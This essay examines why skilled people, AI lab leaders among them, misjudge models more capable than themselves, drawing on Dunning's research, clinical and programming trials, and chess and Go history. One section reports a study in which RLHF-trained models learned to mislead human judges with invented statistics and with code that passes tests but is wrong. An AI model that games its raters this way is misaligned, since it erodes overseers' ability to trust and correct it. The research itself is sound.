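Dunning (2015), in *On Identifying Human Capital*, described the problem of the "flawed evaluator". Most people who judge expertise have gaps in their own, so they miss their own incompetence and also fail to recognise genius and superior ideas in others. Dunning and colleagues have studied the second failure under the name "Cassandra quandary", after the prophet in Greek myth whose true warnings nobody believed.

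SmartPlanet's *Q&A*, an interview with Dunning, describes an experiment from his laboratory. Participants took a logical reasoning test, then estimated other students' scores by looking at their completed tests. They correctly identified a student who had got only four of 20 questions right, but on average they thought that a student with a perfect score had got only 12 or 13 right. Offering up to $50 for accurate estimates did not help. Participants agreed on who the worst performers were, but not on who the best were.

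The agreement ceiling could produce all of these results. A judge agrees with a perfect test only on the questions that the judge also gets right, so a judge who would score 13 would give a perfect test a 13. The average student would score about that, since 45 students in one of the 1999 experiments averaged 12.9 on a 20-question logic test. If each question had five possible answers, as in the grammar test, a student who got four of 20 right would be doing no better than guessing, and random guesses match anybody's answers on about four questions in 20. Judges of every ability would therefore give the worst test about the same score, while each would give the best test their own score. Offering money wouldn't help, because judges who try harder still don't know which of their own answers are wrong.

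These figures deserve some caution because the interview gives only averages, with no sample size, and Dunning's *Vita* (2025) lists no paper since 2015 with "Cassandra quandary" in its title. The arithmetic makes the results plausible, but assessing them properly would require a full account of the experiment.

Groups may do no better. Dizdarević and colleagues, drawing on Dunning's work, wrote that teams quickly recognise their weakest members but tend to see the best member's decisions as potential mistakes. Dunning warned that relying on the "wisdom of crowds" can mislead an organisation when too few people can identify the best idea. If five directors vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each has an 80% chance of being right, the majority has a 94% chance. But if the question is deceptive and each director's chance is only 40%, the majority's chance falls to 32%, and the board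 would do better to let one director, chosen at random, decide.

### What happens when people see what they missed

In some of Dunning's other experiments, people rated themselves and then learned how they had done. In one, participants played Boggle, a game of finding words in a grid of letters. On average, they thought they had missed 18 words, but they had missed 154. The number they missed had no effect on how they rated themselves until the researchers showed them the full list. After that, people who had missed more words rated themselves lower. In a follow-up, participants who learned what they had missed also bet less money on beating another student.

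Boggle makes it especially easy to recognise a more skilled player, because anyone can recognise a word they failed to find. Many mathematical and programming problems are also much easier to check than to solve. Where checking an answer takes as much skill as finding it, a less skilled judge would mistake better answers for errors.

People may also accept a correction in general but exempt the work they care about most. Dunning reported another experiment in which psychology graduate students looked for flaws in the methods of four studies. When they learned which flaws they had missed, they lowered their ratings of their methodological skills, except for skills related specifically to their own research. A lab leader could similarly accept that models are better at science in general, but not that they are better at the leader's own speciality.

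Chess players receive outcome checks for years. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* explained that critics of earlier research had objected that people can define a "good driver" or a "funny joke" to suit themselves. Chess players have less room to do this because they have Elo ratings. Even so, players tend to think that their ratings understate their true ability, by up to 180 points on average, according to a talk published by Patton and Dunning (2026), in *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?*

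Someone 180 points stronger than their rating would score about 0.74 points per game, instead of 0.5, against an opponent with the same rating. Chess programs improved by an average of 42 points a year. At that rate, a program would pass a player who overestimated their strength by 180 points more than four years before the player expected it to. The player could discover the mistake by playing the program a few dozen times. Checking outcomes in this way shows when someone has been surpassed, but people still have to do the checks and accept the results.

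### The statistical critiques

Critics accept that low scorers overestimate themselves, but many doubt that poor self-insight is the reason. One explanation is regression to the mean. Some people in the bottom quarter on a test were unlucky that day, and their self-ratings look too high because they don't reflect the bad luck.

Another explanation for the Dunning-Kruger effect is that everyone guesses badly and leans towards optimism. Suppose every student guessed that they were at the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, who average about the 12th, would overestimate themselves by more than 50 points, while the top quarter would underestimate themselves by about 22. The graph would look much like the Dunning-Kruger one, even though all the students had equally little insight. Burson, Larrick and Klayman, who developed this account in 2006, found that people at every level rated themselves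 lower on difficult tasks, so the best performers made the larger errors. Skilled people can therefore also wrongly believe that others have surpassed them.

Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, concluded that the effect was a statistical artefact of random errors on a bounded scale. A student who scores 95 out of 100 can overestimate their grade by at most five points but underestimate it by many more, and the reverse is true near zero. Magnus and Peresetsky asked 665 students in Moscow to predict their exam grades, with a bonus point for predictions within three points. A model with random errors and a bounded scale reproduced the pattern almost perfectly. But the closest fit assumed errors with a standard deviation of about 30 points, while the actual gaps between predictions and grades had a standard deviation of 13. The limits of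 the scale probably explain part of the pattern, but that fit is weak evidence that they explain all of it.

Dunning had replied to the earlier critics that calling the pattern regression to the mean only relabels it, because the label doesn't explain why people's estimates track their performance so poorly. Correcting for the unreliability of the tests made little difference. Offering students $100 for estimating their own scores exactly also made little difference, and none of them managed to do it.

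*Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct test of the dual burden. It analysed 151 students and graduates who solved puzzles by choosing which of two shapes completed a pattern. One set of 48 puzzles measured each person's skill. A separate set of 90 measured performance and self-knowledge, so that luck on one set could not distort the results on the other. After each of the 90, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

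The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones, a quantity called d′. They also measured how much of that information showed up in people's confidence ratings, called meta-d′ and expressed in the same units. The ratio

efficiency = meta-d′ / d′

shows how well people use the information they have. Suppose a strong solver has a d′ of 2, a weak solver has a d′ of 1, and both have an efficiency of 0.8. Their meta-d′ values are then 1.6 and 0.8. The weak solver uses information just as well but has half as much to use.

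McIntosh and colleagues found a similar pattern. Weak solvers' confidence ratings contained less information about whether their answers were right, but their efficiency was no lower. They were also appropriately less confident than strong solvers. The Dunning-Kruger pattern came overwhelmingly from the performance scores themselves, not from differences in self-insight. The researchers concluded that their results refuted the dual-burden account.

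This undermines the popular idea that incompetent people are especially unaware of their own incompetence. It casts much less doubt on the finding that weaker students are worse at judging others. That finding compares students' estimates with their classmates' scores, so bad luck on a student's own test could not have produced it. It also fits the 2022 result that weak solvers have less information about which answers are right. The main reason to doubt the finding is that it rests on 36 people and only just reached statistical significance. The bottom group's failure to revise their self-ratings is weaker evidence, because people's rough guesses about their rank might not change much whatever they saw.

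The agreement ceiling is unaffected, because it doesn't assume that anybody lacks self-insight. It applies to any judge, humble or arrogant, who has no better standard than their own answers.

### How far the findings apply to lab leaders

Lab leaders are skilled people, which should help them. For a judge who is right with probability p, the apparent accuracy of someone who is right with probability q is

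(1 − p) + (2p − 1)q.

A judge who is right 60% of the time sees a perfect answerer as 60% accurate and a coin-flipper as 50% accurate, so the two are easy to confuse. A judge who is right 95% of the time sees them as 95% and 50% accurate, so skilled leaders should be good at ranking models against one another. But even a leader who is right 95% of the time disagrees with a perfect model on five questions in every hundred and, without a check, would overrule the model on those five, where it could have corrected the leader's mistakes.

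Skill at one task does not make someone a good judge of another. A chief executive who negotiates brilliantly may be in the same position as the bottom group when judging safety evidence. Technical people also overrate themselves within their own field. In a survey of engineers at two companies, 32% at one and 42% at the other put themselves in the top 5%. *Flawed Self-Assessment* (Dunning, Heath and Suls, 2004) reports that other people sometimes predict a person's results better than that person does. A leader could therefore ask colleagues whether a model now does the leader's job better, though colleagues who are worse than the model will also be limited in how well they can judge it.

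The people who most need to act on feedback may also be the least willing to. Patton and Dunning described business students who took a test of emotional intelligence, received their results and were then offered a half-price book on improving it. Among the top quarter, 64% wanted the book, compared with 20% of the bottom quarter. Ignorance of their results can't explain the difference.

Top performers also err by assuming that other people find the same things easy. In Dunning's studies, they overestimated their peers' average score by 26%. A leader who makes the same assumption about a model may trust it with tasks that the leader finds easy but the model does badly.

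Other features of the experiments apply less well to lab leaders judging models. The participants judged students much like themselves, and people with similar training tend to make similar mistakes, while a model may make very different ones. But a model trained to imitate human answers, or to give answers that people rate highly, could share the leader's errors and seem better than it is.

Most participants also judged answers without any explanation. A model can explain its reasoning and respond to objections, which may help a leader see why an answer is right even if they could not have found it themselves. But a persuasive explanation can also lead people to accept a wrong answer, so studies of professionals who work with AI are better evidence on this point than grammar tests.

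Lab leaders also have far more ways to check results than these students did, at least in mathematics, programming and other work with testable results. They can compare a model's scores with those of their own staff, and the agreement ceiling does not apply to such comparisons. Leaders have less evidence when deciding whether to release a model than even the researchers had in these experiments, because the researchers always had an answer key.

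## Experiments in which professionals judge or work with AI

Professionals who work with AI can underrate a model that is better than they are and reject its right answers, or overrate a model and accept its wrong ones. A lab leader who made the first mistake would keep overruling a model after it had surpassed them, while one who made the second might let a model settle safety questions on which their own judgment was better.

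Researchers have studied both mistakes mostly in doctors and programmers, because diagnoses can be marked right or wrong and programming tasks can be timed. The experiments mainly record what people did with a model's answers, which is an imperfect guide to what they believed about the model. A doctor may think a model is the better diagnostician overall and still reject its answer about one patient.

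### Underrating a better model

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases drawn from real patients. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely and proposed next steps. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal reference sources, and the rest had only the reference sources. Graders then scored the answers without knowing which doctors could use GPT-4.

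Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers estimated that it scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without AI (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

The doctors therefore gained almost nothing from using GPT-4, even though it did much better on its own than they did with it. They may have rejected GPT-4's better answers or never seen them. The researchers had refined their own instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts, while 29 of the 50 doctors used such models less than once a month or had never used one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of the proposed explanations.

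*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on complex kidney cases with 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists in France. One group worked without AI. The other group answered alone, then could revise their answers after seeing suggestions that GPT-5 had generated beforehand. The right diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it. GPT-5 alone achieved 77.1%. Because the doctors didn't prompt the model themselves, poor prompting on their part can't explain why they did worse than GPT-5 alone.

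In 178 cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right. After seeing GPT-5's answer, the doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Only one of 69 initially right answers became wrong after the doctor saw a wrong suggestion.

Other recent trials also found that AI helps doctors. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), an assistant that made suggestions during the consultation raised accuracy from 62.3% to 74.6%. *From Tool to Teammate* (2026) tested a version of GPT-4 customised for collaboration. According to Bentegeac and colleagues, doctors scored 85% and 82% under two ways of working with it and 75% with conventional resources, while the AI alone scored 90%. Recent results mostly contradict the earlier finding that access to a model makes no difference, but doctors with AI still tend to do worse than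 the AI alone.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) studied real cases in which general doctors had asked specialists for advice. In 2026 they added a randomised trial in which 101 American doctors each wrote treatment plans for six cases, some with GPT-5.4 and some without AI. The plans were better with AI, but many AI systems scored higher alone than the doctors did with GPT-5.4. Doctors who used GPT-5.4 exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average and often left out valuable recommendations it had made.

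Wu and colleagues calculated that if the doctors had added the AI recommendations they left out, the resulting plans would have been better than both the doctors' actual plans and the AI's. The doctors must therefore have contributed something that the AI's plans lacked, so complete deference would not have been ideal either.

Expertise can make people less willing to take a machine's advice. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore published experiments in which people made an estimate, saw advice and then revised their estimate. The weight a person gives the advice is

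(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

The experiments measured how far people moved their estimates towards advice. Someone who first says 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 45 has moved a quarter of the way, so the advice gets a weight of 0.25. Lay people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. The experiments predate chatbots, and the advice was only a number, which participants could not ask about.

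*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (October 2026) found a similar pattern among doctors, who diagnosed ear diseases from images, saw an AI program's recommendation and then gave a final answer. When the recommendation contradicted their first diagnosis, professors accepted it 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior trainees and 80% for junior ones. Professors have better reason than trainees to trust themselves, but when they rejected a recommendation, their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of 26 cases. This is only suggestive evidence that the professors were too sceptical, because the number of cases is small and the program may have been wrong in some of them too.

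Scepticism is often reasonable, because a model that outperforms doctors on a written case may not do so in a clinic. The doctors in these trials usually worked from tidy summaries that other doctors had prepared. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a systematic review in which models outperformed clinicians in only a third of head-to-head comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

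### Overrating a model's help

The clearest evidence that professionals can overrate AI comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their large software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

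The programmers forecast that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut their time by 20%. It had actually increased their time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists predicting 38%.

These programmers were judging their own work on software they knew well, and they were still wrong about the direction of the effect. They did each task only once, with AI or without it, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. The researchers could estimate the difference only by randomising many tasks and comparing averages. But the programmers were judging how much a tool sped them up, so the result doesn't show that they thought Claude was a better programmer than they were.

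Becker and colleagues warned that the slowdown might not apply to other settings or later models, and it probably did not last. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had reduced working time by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included a 9% slowdown.

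METR considered even these estimates unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. The experiment therefore probably missed the programmers and tasks that benefited most from AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to recruit people for work they disliked.

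A participant in the original trial described doing the same thing in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. The participant could believe that AI had slowed them down a few months earlier, but found a slowdown much harder to believe with newer models such as Claude Opus 4. The participant may well be right about the newer models, but the trial had just shown that programmers' impressions of this kind could be badly wrong.

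In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks that would not otherwise have been worth the time. For example, a researcher might use it to build an elaborate data display in an hour instead of a week, even if the project had little need for one.

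Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more of the questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. The 2025 trial may have taught them caution, but they may also have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do.

With newer models, programmers are more likely to be right that AI speeds them up, but the size of the gain is harder to measure. An AI company will also struggle to measure it if none of its engineers will work without AI. Its leaders then depend on staff estimates, which may exaggerate what the models contribute. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about the value of employees' work, since they may judge it less generously than the employees do.

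### Answers that are more convincing than correct

AI developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the main model learns to produce answers that the second model rates highly. If the raters miss some kinds of mistakes, the main model can improve its score by making them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary training. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They paid 35 experienced readers, including teachers and editors, to judge the answers, with three minutes for each. They also paid ten students with programming experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each.

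For the reading questions, the researchers used one set of ratings from people judging answers to this type of question and another from the general public comparing chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded any program that passed two simple tests, which resembled the checks that people ran. In every case, people approved of more of the model's answers after this training, although the answers were hardly more correct.

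| Training | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general ratings | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The reading model learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests. Its faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes.

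Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether answers were correct. The answers improved, but the judges' approval rose only a little or fell. The judges therefore underrated these models, whereas they had overrated the models trained to win their approval.

Both models were tiny by today's standards, and a judge with more than three minutes would do better. But a leader who tries a new model for a few minutes could easily mistake a more convincing model for a smarter one.

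Many models also display a chain of thought, a step-by-step account of how they reached an answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this encourages unwarranted deference. The apparent reasoning makes a model look as if it thinks. If people also believe that machines are more objective or intelligent than they are, they may accept the model's judgement in place of their own. Yet the displayed steps don't always match the process that produced the answer, and users may see only a summary of them.

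The paper describes earlier experiments and reports none of its own. In one, doctors saw explanations that contradicted medical facts, and some concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, lay people were more easily misled by AI explanations of skin conditions than experienced doctors were.

An experiment on radiologists gives some reason to doubt that seeing an AI's reasoning makes people less careful. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. Some worked without AI. Others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than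 those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis alone.

The reasoning may have helped less than these figures suggest, because GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases that way and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the benefit of seeing its reasoning was no longer significant. But seeing the reasoning did not make the radiologists more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. They gave the same wrong answer as GPT-4 in about 30% of cases, much as they did when it gave little explanation. With the ranked list, they matched a wrong first choice at least 63% of the time. The list may have made its first choice seem safer than it was, because considering alternatives resembles good medical practice.

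### Judging a model by talking to it

A study of persuasion suggests that lab leaders could be misled if they judge how smart a model is by having a long conversation with it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (June 2026) reported on 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model or a human, and then rated their agreement again.

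The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics, while the AI models raised it by 12.9. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still lost by 4.1 points.

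The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally it wrote almost 300 words per message and made about 37 factual claims per conversation, but under these limits it made about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. People could also barely notice falsehoods. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

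When the researchers limited how quickly and how much the AI could write, people rated its arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale and said they had learned less from it. Limiting how much a model writes does not change its knowledge, so a leader could likewise be more impressed by one model than another simply because it had written more.

This is an inference, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes in opinion and did not ask participants to judge whether the AI was smarter than they were. The AI persuaded members of the public, whereas a lab leader knows a lot about AI and would spot some false claims about it. But knowing more about an issue gave people only limited protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

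The AI's influence on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A leader who uses a model every day would have less time to forget its arguments, and could ask it about its own abilities or safety. On those questions, the leader would do better to check a few of the model's claims than to judge how well it argues.

### Which conditions produce which mistake

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both mistakes in the same people. In the study, 46 skin doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA and the medical sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

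In 171 cases, CORA was right and the doctor was wrong, and the doctor adopted the right answer in 110 of them. In 48 cases, the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, and the doctor kept the right answer in 31. The doctors therefore missed 61 right answers by underrating CORA and gave up 17 by overrating it. If they had copied all of CORA's answers, they would have scored about 87.5%.

Whether doctors rejected a correct answer from CORA or abandoned a correct answer of their own depended strongly on whether they thought a source supported CORA's answer. When CORA was right and the doctor was wrong, doctors switched to its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34% if they did not. When CORA was wrong and the doctor was right, doctors kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported CORA's, but in 23 of 25 if they did not. These groups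 are small, and the researchers did not randomise which answers appeared to have support. Some doctors may have judged a source supportive because they already found CORA's answer plausible.

Doctors are most likely to underrate a model when it contradicts an answer they have already given and offers no support they accept, which fits the agreement ceiling. Training may help. Bentegeac and colleagues describe a trial in a lower-middle-income country in which doctors took a course in using AI and then scored 71.4% with a model's help, compared with 42.6% for doctors without that help.

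People are more likely to overrate a model when it gives convincing evidence for a wrong answer, or when they cannot see how they would have done without it. Experience doesn't reliably prevent this. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions from a simulated AI reduced the accuracy of very experienced radiologists from 82.3% to 45.5%. The ear professors who rejected more of an AI's advice than their trainees did were not necessarily better at telling which advice to reject.

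A lab leader could easily make both mistakes about the same model. They might dismiss a correct answer about strategy, where leaders usually have firm views before they ask, and accept a wrong one in a technical field outside their own because it came with detailed reasoning and a list of references.

The best protection would be a record of who was right when the leader and the model disagreed. In the 219 cases where exactly one of CORA and the doctor was right, CORA was right in 171 (78%). A leader could build a similar record by writing down their own decision and the model's before anyone knew the result. If the model was right in 15 of 20 disagreements, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because a coin toss would do at least that well only about 2% of the time. But a leader who disagreed with a model on four major decisions a year would need five years to collect 20 cases, even if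 every one had a clear outcome, and by then the model would be out of date.

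## How chess and Go champions judged the machines that beat them

Chess and Go champions get a clear result at the end of every game, whereas a lab leader comparing their own decisions with a model's might wait years for twenty. Champions who played the programs that were overtaking them therefore provide the clearest evidence, outside experiments, of how very skilled people judge something better than themselves. They often misjudged the programs, both underrating and overrating them.

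### Kasparov and Deep Blue

Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost the first game of his February 1996 match against IBM's computer Deep Blue. He studied the machine's weaknesses, then won three of the other five games and drew two. According to Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, he called that first loss the best thing that ever happened to him, because it made him change his strategy in time. Most experts expected him to score at least four points out of six again in the May 1997 rematch, according to Schaeffer and Plaat's game-by-game account, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997).

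IBM had greatly improved the machine in the meantime. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, explained in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that new hardware roughly doubled its speed and new chips recognised more patterns on the board. Kasparov had asked to see its recent games, but he told Doggers in *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue* that the contract covered only games from official competitions, and Deep Blue had not played any. He prepared for an opponent not much better than commercial programs. Even Campbell thought a drawn match was the most likely result.

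Kasparov won game 1 comfortably. Near the end, in a losing position, Deep Blue made a strange rook move that hastened its defeat. In *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014), Campbell said that a bug had made the machine play at random. He guessed that Kasparov had looked for a deep reason behind the move and overestimated Deep Blue from then on. The writer Nate Silver popularised this story. Kasparov rejects it in his book *Deep Thinking* (2017). According to the summary in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* (Collins, 2017), he had dismissed the move as the kind of thing computers do when they are lost. Campbell admitted that he was speculating, so the story is poor evidence of what Kasparov believed.

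Game 2 is much better evidence. Deep Blue played the slow, strategic chess that computers were supposed to play badly. On move 37 it could have gone after pawns with its queen, but chose a quiet bishop move that left Kasparov without a counterattack. He resigned eight moves later. Players analysing the game online soon found that he could have forced a draw by checking the king endlessly. Kasparov told Doggers he would have tried the drawing move against a human, but assumed the machine could not have missed the draw.

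Kasparov therefore came to New York underrating Deep Blue and, within days, overrated it. After one impressive game from the machine, he trusted it so completely that he resigned a drawn position without checking whether he had to.

After game 3, Kasparov suggested that people might have been choosing some of Deep Blue's moves. He thought he knew how computers played, and could not understand how one could find the bishop move and then overlook an easy draw. Schaeffer and Plaat's simpler explanation was that Deep Blue looked ahead to a limited depth. It spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move instead of its usual three and could search far enough to see the consequences, but the draw was a few moves too deep. A human who played that well would probably have seen the draw, and Kasparov's experience with human opponents had not prepared him for such uneven abilities.

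Better programs later made the suspicion easier to test. Weeks after the match, Kasparov wrote that no other program could evaluate the position correctly. Years later, a reader told US Chess that every home program he tried found the bishop move instantly, and that one of them differed from Deep Blue on only three moves in the game. ChessBase's *Komodo 8* found that modern programs also seriously considered a pawn move in game 5 that had confused Kasparov. These results show that the moves needed no human help, though they don't prove that nobody interfered.

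Kasparov took twenty years to withdraw his accusation of cheating. In *Deep Thinking*, he wrote that he had always answered "I don't know" when asked whether Deep Blue cheated, but that his answer was now "no" (quoted in Schaeffer, 2017, *Kasparov Thinks Deeply about His Battle with a Machine*). He still blamed IBM for hiding useful information, according to *Demis Hassabis reviews "Deep Thinking"* (Hassabis, 2017). In the later interview with Doggers, he again sounded doubtful, saying that all the bugs somehow worked in IBM's favour.

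### AlphaGo and the error of judging an outdated version

In October 2015, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Professionals who studied the games found mistakes and thought the program lacked awareness of the whole board, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* (Youkyung Lee, 2016) reported that the South Korean champion Lee Sedol, who was to play AlphaGo the following March, predicted he would win 5–0 or 4–1. He said the October games showed a program slightly weaker than himself, and that it had not had enough time to improve, but that in a year or two the result would be hard to guess.

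The day before the match, DeepMind explained to Lee Sedol how AlphaGo worked. He then said that it might have acquired some human intuition. He became less sure of winning every game but still expected to win the match, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*. He told The Korea Times (2016) that he had never thought about losing the first game. Confidence helps a competitor, so his public forecasts may have been bolder than his private ones.

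Lee lost the first three games, won the fourth and lost the fifth. His forecast was reasonable for the version that played Fan in October, but DeepMind had improved the program by March. DeepMind later published Elo ratings of 3,144 for the October version and 3,739 for the March version. *The presentation of self in the age of ChatGPT* puts Lee's own rating at about 3,500. Under the Elo formula, he could expect to win 4.4 games out of five against the October version, which closely matches his prediction, and one out of five against the March version. The second figure is partly circular, because DeepMind used the match results to tie AlphaGo's ratings to human ones.

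Anyone who judges a program by its old games underrates it by as much as it has improved since. AlphaGo gained 595 rating points in about five months. Chess programs have historically gained an average of 42 points a year, so the same improvement would have taken them about 14 years. Lee understood that AlphaGo was improving but badly underestimated how fast. Kasparov's supporters had made a similar error when they based their forecasts on the 1996 match.

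Fan's defeat, five months before Lee's match, shocked the Go world. It was the kind of early warning that should help if machines pass the weaker members of a group first. But Fan ranked only 633rd in the world, so a program far below Lee's level could also have beaten him. The warning in chess was even longer. According to Collins, Kasparov reckoned that machines were already better than all but the top 5% of players in 1977. People whom a machine has passed can report that it is better than they are, but they cannot easily judge how far it is from passing the champion.

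On move 37 of game 2 against Lee, AlphaGo made a move that professionals would hardly ever have played. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human choosing it at one in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. Anyone who judged AlphaGo by its agreement with experts would have counted the move as a mistake. But AlphaGo won the game, which gave players a reason to study the move instead of dismissing it.

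### How many defeats it took

A single match is weaker evidence of which player is better than it looks. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½, with three games drawn. If two equally strong players draw half their games, each has about a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. Kasparov's belief that he was still the better player was therefore reasonable, and Schaeffer and Plaat, who admired Deep Blue, shared it. They thought he had played better chess and wasted his chances. He also had some real excuses, including poor choices of opening and a schedule that gave him no rest before the last game.

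A longer series could have settled the argument, but IBM refused a rematch. Campbell said the team had achieved its goal and wanted to move on. Kasparov drew matches with two other programs in 2003, and told Doggers that the competition was not over until 2005 or 2006. AI Impacts, working from ratings, put the date at 2006. Kasparov therefore judged the date well in hindsight, after he had seen many more games between strong players and machines.

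Go players had to accept defeat sooner. Lee's 4–1 loss was not conclusive, since a player has about a 19% chance of winning at least four of five games against an equal opponent. *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee* (Janjevic, 2016) reported that Lee said afterwards that humans could still challenge AlphaGo. Google's diary of the match, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, had suggested after Lee's one win that he was learning to read the program and that the last game would be much closer. Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, had expected Lee to win. After Lee's first defeat, Ke wrote on social media that AlphaGo could not beat him.

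Over the following New Year, an improved version won all 60 fast games it played online against leading professionals, including Ke. An equal opponent would win all 60 about once in a billion billion attempts. Ke could study those games before his own match in May 2017, whereas Lee had only ten early games to study, according to the University of Alberta's *UAlberta-spawned AlphaGo program takes on world's top player*. Ke lost 3–0. By then his opinion of human play had changed completely, and *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his remark that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Within months, the version that beat him lost 89 of 100 games to a newer one, AlphaGo Zero.

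Ke went from confidence to acceptance in about a year, while the argument in chess lasted most of a decade. Temperament may explain part of the difference, and AlphaGo had a much larger lead. DeepMind also kept playing AlphaGo against strong opponents in public, whereas IBM retired its machine after one narrow win. Each defeat by AlphaGo made it less plausible to blame the next on bad luck or tiredness.

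Lab leaders seldom get to make the same decision twice, and they can blame a bad one on a rival, a regulator or the market, much as Kasparov blamed the playing conditions. The reactions of a few champions cannot show how quickly people would accept that a machine was better than them if there were no score. The champions also had no say over whether IBM or DeepMind built a stronger program, so their reactions are weak evidence of how someone with that power would use it.

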